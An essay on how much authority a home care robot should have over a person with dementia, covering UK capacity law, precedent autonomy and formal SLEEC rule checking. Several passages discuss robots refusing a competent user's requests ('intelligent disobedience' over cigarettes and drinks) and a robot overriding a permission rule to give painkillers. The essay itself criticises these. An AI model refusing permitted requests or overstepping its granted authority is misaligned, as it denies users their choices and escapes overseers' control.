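UK law has recently given present feelings more weight, and the results worry disability charities. Under the *Cheshire West* ruling of 2014, a person who lacked capacity was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if she seemed content, and she was entitled to an independent check. Lady Hale wrote in the ruling that "a gilded cage is still a cage". *A new era for detention in care* (Souresh and Cairns, 2026) reports that yearly referrals for authorisation rose from 13,700 before the ruling to 332,455 in 2023/24.

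In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Under the ruling, someone without legal capacity can validly consent to confinement if she is aware enough of her situation to know and communicate whether she is happy with it, but nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. Wells (2026) writes in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the court has arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee against unlawful detention. Three charities called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

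The charities have a point. A person's contentment can lose her the right to have someone check on her, even though listening to her present feelings seems to give her more say. A robot that scores smiles could supply large amounts of evidence of that contentment. Official guidance from the Department of Health and Social Care, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent. It asks them to consider whether sedation, fear of the consequences or not wanting to be a burden has affected what the person expresses. Staff should refer the case if someone seems content on some days and objects on others.

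A robot that only listens for falls in Ruth's own flat is unlikely to deprive her of liberty, since under the guidance restrictions at home would have to be greater to count. Parking it across her bedroom door at night is more serious. Under the Act, restricting someone's movement is restraint whether or not she resists. The Act allows it only if a carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and if it is proportionate to that harm. The right to private life may matter even without confinement. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes a case about twin sisters in which a judge considered what that right requires when a person is not deprived of liberty.

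### Earlier and later wishes in dementia

None of these legal standards fully explains why a woman's earlier wishes should bind anyone once she has stopped caring about them. The best-known argument that they should is by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he begins by asking why we let competent people make bad decisions. His answer, the integrity view, is that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. He rejects the explanation that each of us knows our own interests best, because we also let people smoke who themselves think they would be better off stopping.

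Dworkin argues that someone with serious dementia can no longer control her life as a whole, so she has no right based on autonomy to have her present choices respected. She is still entitled to decisions in her best interests. Her earlier decisions keep their force, because controlling your whole life includes deciding what happens after you lose control of it. He calls this precedent autonomy.

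Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions, has an accident and then begs for blood. If the man is thinking clearly, doctors should give it, because he has changed his mind. If the accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy, because he has lost the capacity to revoke his decision. The same reasoning applies to a person with dementia who once refused life-prolonging treatment and now pleads for it. Dworkin accepts that autonomy requires doctors to refuse the plea, a consequence he calls "austere", but he allows that we might treat the patient anyway for other reasons, such as humanity.

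Precedent autonomy requires an actual decision that the person made with circumstances like her present ones in mind. A guess based on her old habits is only evidence about her best interests, and Dworkin says most people with dementia have left no such decision. He also defines capacity differently from the Act, as a general ability to run a life by coherent values. A woman could therefore fail the Act's test for a complicated medical decision and still have a right to autonomy on his view.

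In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin added an argument about well-being that distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the first as interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, and the second as interests in what a person values actually coming about, whether or not she experiences it. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, which someone can serve after his death. Dworkin applied the distinction to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who always seemed cheerful. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, if Margo had earlier signed a directive against life-prolonging treatment and then caught pneumonia, Dworkin would follow the directive, and he thought ignoring it would be the greater cruelty.

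The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in 1986 that decisions can affect only the present and the future, so a surrogate should do what is best for the patient as she is now, not serve interests she no longer has. Dresser also questioned whether the patient is still the person who signed the advance directive if almost no memory or personality connects the two. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that people should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life.

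Dresser is persuasive about Margo, whose present pleasures are obvious. Privacy is harder to account for if we consider only the patient's present state. One writer quoted in *Remaining True to Ourselves* calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely compromised minds. If so, filming such a patient does not harm her if she never notices the camera. Dworkin's sailor helps explain why many families would still feel that the filming wronged her.

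In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She separates the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them. A man in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to arrange a family visit but still be convinced that family matters, and someone else can arrange the visit for him. In her encyclopedia entry, she imagines a woman who once prized independence above everything and did not want to live with Alzheimer's disease. She now values her family and no longer cares about independence. Jaworska argues that the woman's present values should guide her care because she can still value things.

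It is hard in practice to tell a value from a passing want. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* quotes a passage from Dworkin that offers a clue. He says that people who don't share his tastes "are not making a mistake". Someone who values her family, by contrast, would think it a mistake to stop caring about them. A carer might recognise a woman's values from what she is ashamed of, or from what she insists other people ought to do. A robot that counted her requests would learn only that she asks for tea more often than she asks for her daughter.

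Even this test may be too demanding late in the disease. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that the ability to control one's experience by choosing deserves protection in itself, and *Advance decisions in dementia* makes a similar case for the "sense of liberty" that present choices give. For example, a woman may still want the door open when she no longer holds any values that others can identify.

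### Should a home robot ever overrule a competent user?

The philosopher Belén Liedo (2024) argues that home robots for older people who live independently and clearly have capacity "should never act paternalistically", meaning that they should not interfere with someone's freedom for that person's own good. Her paper, *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, discusses ROB-IN, a Spanish project to build such a robot. She gives the example of a user who salts her food against medical advice. A relative who tried to take away the salt might be justified, but a robot would not be.

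Liedo presumes that these users can decide for themselves, and adds that prejudice about age makes others too quick to doubt it. She then draws on Tsung-Hsing Ho, who argues that paternalism is permissible only within a certain kind of relationship. For example, a parent may stop a child eating sweets, but a stranger may not. A robot cannot have the required relationship with anyone. Finally, she points out that the user will have relatives and health staff nearby, so nobody needs to leave these conflicts to a machine.

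Ruth's second year fits the rule well. She refuses tablets that upset her stomach and can explain why, so the robot should accept her refusal. The rule also applies to restrictions she arranged herself. Suppose she asks the robot in January not to bring her biscuits, however much she begs, and in March she begs. If her mind is clear in March, the robot should bring the biscuits, even though keeping to her own restriction may seem respectful. She is like the Jehovah's Witness who changes his mind with a clear head. The robot can remind her of what she said in January.

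The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows whether the user is currently competent. Some diabetes tablets can lower blood sugar too far, which may leave a person temporarily confused. If Ruth is sweating and muddled at midnight and tells the robot to go away, she may not be competent to refuse help, although she was competent at supper. A robot can't reliably determine whether she is, so calling someone seems right even though she has told it to leave.

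Liedo's rule also stops applying just as Ruth's difficulties begin, because Liedo holds that a user who loses capacity is no longer suitable for this type of robot. That is a reasonable limit for a project aimed at independent people, but people rarely lose capacity on a particular day. Removing the robot in the third or fourth year would deprive Ruth of a familiar machine when she would be least able to learn to use another.

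In fact, she opposes paternalism by a robot only "in the absence of human supervision", and allows the robot to take part in paternalistic actions that people have decided on and can justify. Ho's argument supports this narrower claim, because when Miriam has good reason to lock away the spare tablets, it is her relationship with her mother that counts, even if the robot holds the key. The narrower claim is right for competent users, but because it is mainly about who decides, it is less helpful at midnight, when the people who should decide are asleep.

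### Ruth's bedroom

Suppose that in the first year, along with her other instructions, Ruth bans the robot from watching or listening in her bedroom. Miriam thinks this is foolish because people fall at night. Under every standard, the decision is Ruth's. She has mild cognitive impairment, but she understands what the ban means and has her reasons, so the question of best interests doesn't arise.

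How the technician records the ban matters in this year. A setting that reads "bedroom: off" will be almost useless later, because it won't show what she was trying to protect. The entry should contain the date, the question she answered and her reply in her own words. It also helps to ask her whether she would still want the robot kept out if she were often frightened at night and had forgotten this conversation. Her answer would come closer to the kind of decision that Dworkin requires, but it would still be a guess about a life she hasn't lived, so it shouldn't settle everything.

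By the third year Ruth has forgotten the ban, and she asks why the robot always stops at her door. Miriam, who now wants daily reports, suggests monitoring the bedroom as well. Ruth has not withdrawn the ban by forgetting it. Someone should explain to her, at a good time of day, what the robot would record, who would see it and what might happen without it. They should also tell her what she said two years earlier, since she would probably want to know. If she can remember this long enough to weigh it, she decides again whether to keep the ban.

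If she can't, the ban should probably stay. Substituted judgment favours keeping it because she ranked privacy above safety. Under Article 12, the old instruction is the best available interpretation of her will, since she has expressed nothing against it. The Act would allow her safety more weight, but it also requires the decision-maker to look for a less restrictive option, such as a bedside mat that registers when she gets up. Someone who holds Dresser's view would ask only how monitoring would affect Ruth from now on, and might switch it on if she seemed untroubled.

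In the fifth year Ruth wakes at two in the morning and calls out to the robot, "Stay with me." She is asking for company, and what she banned was monitoring, so her request contradicts the ban less directly than it seems to. She needs to understand only simple information to make this choice, so she may well have capacity to make it, even though she could no longer decide about storing recordings or sending them to Miriam. A well-designed robot could come in, keep the light low and talk to her without saving sound or pictures. It would still need to sense its surroundings to move safely, and a person should have checked beforehand what happens to that data.

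If the robot could not come in without recording, the standards would conflict. For Dworkin, Ruth still has an interest in not being watched even though she has forgotten it, but her ban binds as precedent autonomy only if she had nights like this in mind. Dresser would give more weight to the fear Ruth feels now. Jaworska would ask whether the request expresses something Ruth values. If Ruth keeps saying that nobody should have to be alone at night, and asks after Miriam and her friends, closeness to people may have become more important to her than privacy. In that case the new value should prevail, but a robot may be a poor way to serve it.

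Substituted judgment is less certain than it was in the third year. The Ruth who ranked privacy first might have accepted having a talking machine at 85 or been appalled by the idea. Article 12 gives her supporters no rule for choosing between her clear present preference and her older, more considered will. Under the Act, someone would consult Miriam and the nurse, weigh the request together with the ban, and look for the least intrusive arrangement that comforts Ruth.

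The philosophers argue mainly about whether to let someone die, which can't be undone. Most of a care robot's choices are smaller, and Ruth's family can try an arrangement for a fortnight and see whether she sleeps better and seems glad of the company. They should also find out why she is calling, because she may be in pain or need the toilet. If the robot has answered every call for a month, it may have helped to create the habit. The family has little research to guide them. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, notes that researchers have not followed up the ethical consequences of these robot projects after they end.

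A robot that always followed Ruth's latest expressed preference would mistake "Stay with me" for permission to record, and delete a protection she can no longer remember to ask for. It would also give power to whoever spoke to her last. If Miriam says, "You don't mind the camera, do you, Mum?", Ruth may agree so as not to be a nuisance. Her answers may change within an hour, and a robot that updated its settings each time would not be respecting anything she had decided.

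Always following Ruth's first preference fails too. It would have stopped her from changing her mind in the second year, when she was fully entitled to. In the fifth year, it would leave her alone and frightened at night because of something she said before she had ever felt that way. The Act requires carers to consider her present feelings as well as her past ones, and even Dworkin wouldn't enforce an instruction that she had withdrawn while competent. A profile of her values learned over the years would be a better starting point than either approach, but someone would still have to judge whether a recent change reflected a new value, a bad night or a symptom.

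One workable rule is to treat requests for less access differently from requests for more. If Ruth tells the robot to leave the room or stop listening, it does so at once, in any year, unless there are signs of an emergency. If she seems to allow more access, it does what she asks that night, keeps the old limits on recording and sharing, and leaves the decision about any lasting change to a person who has talked with her. This will sometimes be too cautious. Ruth might fall in the bedroom during the week before the nurse's visit, with the sensor still off, and Miriam would find it hard to accept that the robot had kept it off because of a promise her mother no longer remembered.

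## Setting the limits of the robot's authority

The rule for Ruth's bedroom lets the robot withdraw on its own, but a person must approve any lasting increase in its access. A developer needs to divide up everything else the robot can do in a similar way. A simple division has four categories: the robot acts alone, asks the person it cares for first, passes the decision to a carer, or never does the thing at all.

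### Sorting decisions

Five criteria help to place an action. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action. Ruth can switch off a lamp that the robot turned on, but she can't take back a tablet she has swallowed. Urgency is how much harm would come from waiting for a human answer. Severity is how bad the result would be if the robot chose wrongly, including by doing nothing. Intrusiveness covers touching Ruth, entering private rooms and passing on information. The last criterion is whether informed people agree. If Ruth, Miriam and the nurse all want the robot to ring for help after a fall, the developer can program that in advance. If they disagree about how many missed tablets justify a call, the robot shouldn't decide for them.

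A developer might be tempted to score each criterion and add up the scores. Enough urgency could then outweigh any amount of intrusion, and the robot might hold Ruth down to give her medicine. It is safer to ask questions in a fixed order:

1. Would the action force, restrain or deceive her, or be acceptable only if she lacked capacity? The robot never does it.
2. Could she come to serious harm before a person can respond? The robot takes the least intrusive step that could help, usually calling someone.
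3. Is the action hard to undo, or do informed people disagree about it? The robot passes it to a carer, who may have decided in advance, as a doctor does with a prescription.
4. Does it touch her, enter a private space or share something new? The robot asks first.
5. If none of these applies, the robot acts alone.

If the robot passes a decision to a carer while Ruth has capacity, the carer should talk to her about it but gains no power to overrule her.

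| Decision | Category | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the room when she says so | Alone | Easy to undo, and less intrusive than staying | Signs of an emergency |
| Call for help when she has collapsed | Alone | Urgent and severe, and everyone agrees | She answers and explains |
| Enter the bedroom at night | Ask first | Private space | She calls out, or something falls |
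| Respond to a week of refused tablets | Carer | Her reasons matter, and people may disagree | Sudden illness makes it urgent |
| Give a dose she may already have had | Carer | Nobody can undo it | The nurse confirms that she missed it |
| Hide a tablet in food, or block her door | Never | Deception or force | Nothing |

*Care robots in residential homes for elderly people*, a doctoral thesis from Nottingham, argues that care without consent can reduce a patient's dignity, and that these reductions "can be cumulative and devastating". This is a reason for the robot to ask Ruth for consent often. But constant questions are tiring, so she should be able to give standing permission for routine help and cancel it with a word.

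### Drawing the lines with carers and the person cared for

A developer who filled in this table alone would miss things that only the people involved know. *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (van Wynsberghe, 2016) sets out a six-step procedure for finding these things out, called care-centred value sensitive design. Ordinary value sensitive design takes ethical and social values into account throughout the making of a computer system, but critics say it gives no grounds for choosing the values. Van Wynsberghe takes hers from the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four stages. Noticing a need requires attentiveness, taking it on requires responsibility, and doing the work requires competence. The final stage is reciprocity, in which the person's response shows whether the care met the need.

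Researchers first observe the care before the robot arrives, including its faults. They then analyse who does what and how the four values appear in that care. Third, they describe the robot's abilities and appearance. Fourth, they describe the same care with the robot present, imagining it in detail if no working robot exists. Finally, they compare the two accounts and make recommendations about the robot's design, its use or policy.

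Suppose a team does this for Ruth's evening tablets. Before the robot comes, Miriam rings at six to ask whether her mother has taken them, and she also hears if Ruth slept badly or her stomach hurts. With the robot, Ruth misses fewer tablets, so competence improves. But Miriam has less reason to ring, and nobody hears about Ruth's sleep or her stomach. The team might let the robot give reminders on its own but have it offer to put Ruth through to Miriam if she refuses a tablet. The team might not have got this idea from an interview, because neither woman thinks of the phone call as medical care.

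The procedure shows what would be lost under each limit, but it has no rule for when Ruth and Miriam want different limits. Van Wynsberghe also restricts the procedure to care in which the recipient interacts intentionally with the carer. She says that a person in a coma cannot do this, though that person still deserves care. Some people in the last stage of dementia, who are the least able to object to a badly chosen limit, may be in the same position.

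There is little evidence about how well the method works. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* calls it arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots, but *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reported in 2024 that no known empirical study had followed it. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, has since worked on putting it into practice in robotics.

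### Forcing someone to take medicine

The temptation to override someone will often be strongest over medicine. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues used a story set in a hospital in 2035 to test how people judge this. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses medicine. The chief physician insists on it, but the nurse has reason to think it isn't essential. The nurse is either a woman called Lena or a robot, and either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the physician. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct using ten statements, for example that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. These ratings gave a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores for conduct judged more favourably.

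| Participants | What else the researchers varied | How far the robot scored below the human for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo, Finland | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 268 library visitors in Helsinki | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | Lower again |

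When the nurse respected the refusal, the robot and the human generally scored about the same. Vanderelst, Jorgenson and Willems (2023) point out in *Are Robots to be Created in Our Own Image?* that researchers in artificial morality assume people hold robots and humans to the same standards. The nurse experiments suggest that people hold them to different standards on the use of force.

Participants preferred that an incompetent human nurse obey the doctor, by 0.35 points, but showed no such preference for an incompetent robot. They also gave lower scores when the patient died, whatever the nurse had done, although the story didn't link the death to the decision. If a robot accepts a person's refusal and the person dies soon afterwards of an unrelated cause, the family may therefore blame the robot. The care plan should record who approved the rule and why.

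Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about the version in which a robot uses force. Most responded with aversion or fear, and many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot about the robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse because she would know what she was doing, while others said she could at least question the doctor and explain the order. The interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, and a current robot could discuss its orders fluently. But that ability wouldn't change the view of the two-thirds of residents who held the doctor or the programmer responsible.

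The experiments don't show what people think about life-saving treatment, because the medicine in the story wasn't essential. Respecting the patient also always meant disobeying the doctor, so the scores don't show whether participants approved of the respect or the disobedience. The case for banning robots from forcing medication doesn't depend on these results. Forced medication is intrusive and hard to undo, and a robot that misreads Ruth's condition could injure her.

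A robot that is banned from using force can still offer medicine. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, who tried out a humanoid companion with 11 older adults and nine care partners, say in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that a robot must be able to determine when to dispense medicine that a patient hasn't requested. The robot can bring Ruth a tablet she has forgotten, provided she can still refuse it.

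### When to decline an order

Sometimes the robot has a reason not to provide what the person wants. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) propose a way to handle this in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, an entry for an ethics challenge at a robotics conference. The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dogs, which learn to disobey unsafe commands.

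Their example is Mohammed, a care-home resident who has breathing problems and depression and misses smoking. The robot reasons in five steps:

1. **Global objectives.** The robot starts from constant aims, such as the residents' health and safety.
2. **Local objective.** It works out what Mohammed wants now, which is to relax.
3. **Plan recognition.** It works out how he means to do it. He asks for a bag from another room that may contain cigarettes. The robot offers him chewing gum that is closer, he insists on the bag, and the robot infers that he wants to smoke.
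4. **Consistency check.** It compares this plan with the global objectives and finds a conflict, because smoking could worsen his breathing.
5. **Mediation.** It declines, explains why and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

Paster and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The bag might contain a phone. The framework assumes that Mohammed shares the robot's goal of protecting his health, but he might prefer to smoke. It also leaves designers to decide when the robot should disobey. They suggest testing the idea in simulation and in a game where people play the resident and the robot, but report no results.

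The comparison with guide dogs counts against refusing Mohammed. A dog that stops at the kerb has noticed a car that its handler can't see, and the handler doesn't want to be run over. But Mohammed already knows about his cigarettes. If he has capacity, the robot should bring him his own bag, perhaps with a reminder that the home bans smoking, and staff can deal with it if he smokes.

Ruth is more like the dog's handler when she asks in the third year for a dose she has already taken. The robot should tell her that she took it at eight, decline to bring another and offer to ring the nurse. If she goes to get the box herself, the robot may call someone but shouldn't block her. It should also decline an order to fetch another resident's wallet or medical records, because obeying would harm someone who has no say in it.

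A harder case is a refusal meant to keep someone active. In the ACCOMPANY focus groups, participants discussed whether Marie's robot should refuse to fetch her drinks so that she would walk to the kitchen. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, analysed the answers of 55 older people, 30 unpaid carers and 37 professionals. Most of the older participants wanted the user to stay in control, and one said of older people that "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'". Some participants feared that Marie would become dehydrated. Yet older participants also thought that someone who had accepted a robot on agreed terms should keep to those terms.

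Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to fetch the drink, although a robot that does too much can weaken the abilities a person still has. The robot could suggest going to the kitchen together, then bring the water if Marie says no. Her earlier agreement justifies the suggestion but not leaving her thirsty. The study selected older people without cognitive decline, so it offers little guidance for Ruth's later years.

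### Whose orders count

Suppose Miriam bought Ruth's robot and a care agency maintains it. In Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), the Open Roboethics initiative asks whether it matters if the patient, a hospital or a relative bought the machine. It shouldn't matter much. A daughter who pays for her mother's cleaner doesn't gain the right to have her mother's letters opened. But owning the robot lets Miriam take it away, which gives her considerable power over someone who relies on it. Some unpaid carers in the focus groups suggested withdrawing a robot from a user who wouldn't follow its instructions. Under that threat, Ruth might take every suggestion as an order.

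A person's role is a better basis for authority. Paster and colleagues cite Murphy and Woods's proposal that robots should respond to people "as appropriate for their roles". Ruth would direct the robot in whatever concerns her body, her home and the company she keeps. The nurse would set the medicine schedule that Ruth has accepted, and Miriam would receive the reports her mother has agreed to. The agency could repair the robot but couldn't make it record more. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, likewise give priority to the autonomy of frail older people with capacity. If Ruth loses the capacity to make a decision, her authority over it doesn't pass automatically to whoever has the app.

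People in these roles will still come into conflict. If Miriam uses the app to demand a report of every missed tablet, the robot should keep the narrower setting, tell her it can't change this, and put the question on the list for the nurse's next visit. It should also let Ruth know that someone asked. When explaining the refusal to Miriam, it shouldn't repeat what Ruth said about her in private.

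### When nobody answers

Passing a decision to a carer works only if a carer responds. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), imagine a robot looking after a largely immobile person who wakes in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot must keep pain as low as possible, but it must also get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any medicine. It can't reach the supervisor because the connection is down, but it knows the painkiller would be harmless.

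Scheutz and Malle express the problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Let O mean "it is obligatory that", G that the robot gives the painkiller, and P that it has permission. The robot has two rules:

- If not P, then O(not G).
- If the person is in pain, then O(G).

The person is in pain and the robot has no permission, so both O(G) and O(not G) follow. The robot can't do both.

Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving the conflict with the principle that "ought implies can", meaning nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The robot can't obtain permission, so it has no duty to obtain it. They say it can then also drop the rule against giving medicine without permission, give the painkiller and justify the decision to the supervisor later.

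The last step doesn't follow. The principle removes the duty to reach the supervisor, because that is impossible, but the robot can still obey the rule against giving medicine without permission by withholding the medicine. If a failed call cancelled that rule, the robot would gain authority that no clinician had given it just because a router broke.

Scheutz and Malle also describe a program that checks each planned action against a list of forbidden ones. When it finds a match, it searches for an alternative. If there is none, it runs a moral reasoning module, which may recommend overriding the prohibition if refraining would be worse than acting. The program records the alternatives and overrides. This could work for some decisions that normally go to a carer, but the override should not apply to actions in the "never" category.

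It would be better to settle the matter before the connection fails. The clinician could authorise one dose of a named painkiller if the person asks, none has been logged in the past six hours and nobody answers within 15 minutes. The robot would then have permission to give it, so the two duties would no longer conflict. The clinician should also ask whether the original rule was too strict. A person with capacity who could reach the cupboard could take an ordinary painkiller without ringing anyone, and immobility is a poor reason to give her less control.

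Every decision that the robot passes on needs a plan of this kind. It should list the people to call in order, how long to wait for each, and what the robot does if nobody answers. The robot must not treat silence as consent from Ruth or as permission from her carers. If Ruth misses one tablet and Miriam doesn't pick up, the robot can leave a message and wait until morning, provided Ruth has agreed to such messages. If Ruth is sweating and confused at midnight, it should briefly try Miriam and the out-of-hours nurse, then ring the emergency services. Meanwhile, it can do what the nurse has approved, such as offering juice if Ruth is awake and able to swallow.

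Respess and colleagues want robots to distinguish an intruder from a neighbour who has heard a fall. A robot might not be able to judge a stranger's intentions reliably, so Ruth could choose in advance which neighbours it may let in.

The robot should also test its connection every day and tell Ruth when it can't reach anyone, so that she doesn't first learn of the fault in an emergency. Everyone on the list must have agreed to be on it. If Miriam turns her phone off at night and the agency closes at six, the supplier should arrange night cover before installing the robot, because its safety depends on someone answering.

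## Writing norms as rules and checking them for conflicts

The clinician's permission to give a painkiller when nobody answers is already a rule with conditions. Anyone can check a single rule by reading it. But a care robot may need dozens, and the nurses, lawyers, relatives and engineers who write them may never meet. They can then write two sensible rules that the robot cannot obey together.

Researchers, many of them at the University of York, have developed a formal language for such rules and software that checks the rules for faults. They call the norms SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with five stages: listing the robot's capabilities, eliciting rules, checking the rules, implementing them and verifying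 the design. Its example is ALMI, a prototype mobile robot with an arm, meant for someone at home with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps the user cook pasta by bringing ingredients and giving reminders about each step. It also calls emergency support if it finds the user on the floor or a smoke alarm sounds.

### From capabilities to rules

Developers begin by listing what the robot can perceive and do. The language divides the list into events, which happen at a moment, and measures, which are facts the robot can look up when it needs them. A smoke alarm is an event, and whether the user is busy is a measure. Some capabilities create moral problems, as a camera does for privacy, and others become necessary for moral reasons. For example, a robot that can notice someone is ill also needs a way to fetch help. Similarly, thinking about autonomy led the ALMI researchers to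 add a check on whether a person on the floor assents to a call.

In the elicitation stage, ethicists, lawyers, users and others choose the principles that matter and find a proxy for each. For ALMI, the proxy for autonomy is assent, which the robot detects by voice recognition. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) is the source of this method and also applies it to dignity. Its examples include using a person's preferred title, letting them make their own tea and leaving doors open so that they can move around easily. Leaving doors open could conflict with privacy, because a closed door is an obvious proxy for privacy. Townsend and colleagues accept that applying a principle always takes judgement.

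The elicitation stage gave ALMI three sample rules:

- At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

The formal versions are nearly as readable. The smoke rule, for example, is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". Each "unless" clause, called a defeater, cancels or replaces what the rule would otherwise require.

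### A fall, a refusal and a fire

Suppose Ruth's robot follows ALMI's rules. She slips in the kitchen, isn't hurt, and tells the robot not to call anyone. Then a pan catches fire. The smoke rule now requires a call that the fall rule forbids.

Whether the robot can obey both rules depends on when the alarm sounds. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban on calling as four minutes in their list of rules but as three in their explanation; this example uses four. If the fall happens at minute 0, the ban lasts until minute 4. If the alarm sounds at minute *s*, the robot must call between *s* and *s* + 2, which the ban makes impossible when *s* + 2 is no more than 4. Any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall therefore forces the robot to break a rule. In general, if the ban lasts *b* minutes and the fire call is due within *d* minutes of the alarm, the rules conflict for alarms from minute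 0 to minute *b* − *d*.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The robot has two minutes to make the fire call, so it always has time to call after the ban ends, provided the alarm doesn't sound before the fall.

| When the alarm sounds | Fire call due by | Four-minute ban | One-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ minutes before the fall, with no call made yet | Minute ½ | Impossible | Impossible |
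| At the moment of the fall | Minute 2 | Impossible | Possible after minute 1 |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | Impossible | Possible at once |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Possible after minute 4 | Possible at once |

The top row shows a case that the shorter ban doesn't fix. The smoke rule lets the robot wait up to two minutes, so it may not have called yet when Ruth falls and refuses help. It then has half a minute left to call but is banned from calling for one minute. A robot that called as soon as it heard the alarm would avoid this, but the rule doesn't require it to.

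The shorter ban also weakens Ruth's refusal. After one minute, the fall rule no longer stops the robot from calling, even if there is no fire and she still doesn't want help. And if the alarm sounds just as she falls, the robot has to wait a minute before reporting a fire, even though she only refused help with the fall.

It would be better to give the smoke rule priority. Adding "unless there is smoke" to the fall rule wouldn't be enough because, under the language's formal definition, the robot checks a defeater when the rule is triggered. If the fire started a minute after the fall, the ban would already be in force. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in their account of how to implement the rules, and this works whether the fall or the fire comes first. The ban could then stay at four minutes or longer. But the developer must include the priority in the rules that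 the software checks, or the software will check different rules from the ones the robot follows.

### What the checking software can find

There are two methods of checking the rules. One, used in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), translates them into tock-CSP, a notation for processes in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A program called a model checker then explores the possible sequences of events and compares the rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundant rules.

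In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) instead turn the whole set of rules into logical formulas. A solver then looks for a history of events that satisfies them all. This method can find faults that involve more than two rules, and it can compare the rules with what people want to happen or to prevent. It checks for four main faults.

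Rules conflict when the robot cannot obey all of them. Some conflicts arise every time the rules apply. If one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids opening them until 40 minutes after it, the robot will break a rule every time someone asks. Others, like the fall and the fire, arise only in particular situations and are much easier to miss.

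A rule is redundant if removing it changes nothing. Suppose the robot must signal as soon as someone asks it to open the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. Another rule requiring it to open them within 30 minutes of the request would be redundant. Redundancy is mostly harmless at first, but if someone later changes the 20 minutes to 40, the 30-minute rule, which people may have forgotten, becomes the stricter limit.

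Rules are over-restrictive if they prevent the robot from doing something it ought to be able to do. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the person within 15 minutes of calling. Someone then asks that the robot stay with the person for at least 30 minutes. It can't, because it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

ALMI's fall rule has a more serious fault of this kind. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help for the person who most needs it. Calinescu and colleagues' revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent. The robot therefore needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response, and the developers have to return to the first stage to add it.

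Rules are insufficient if the robot can obey them all and still do something people want to prevent. The revised fall rule seems to have this fault too. Suppose Ruth's blood sugar is low and she is lying on the floor, confused, and tells the robot to go away. She is responsive and hasn't assented, so the robot must wait one minute before calling for help. After that, the rule allows a call but doesn't require one. The robot could leave her there all night without breaking any of the three rules. The solver could detect this problem, but only if someone thought to enter "a confused person gets no help" as a concern.

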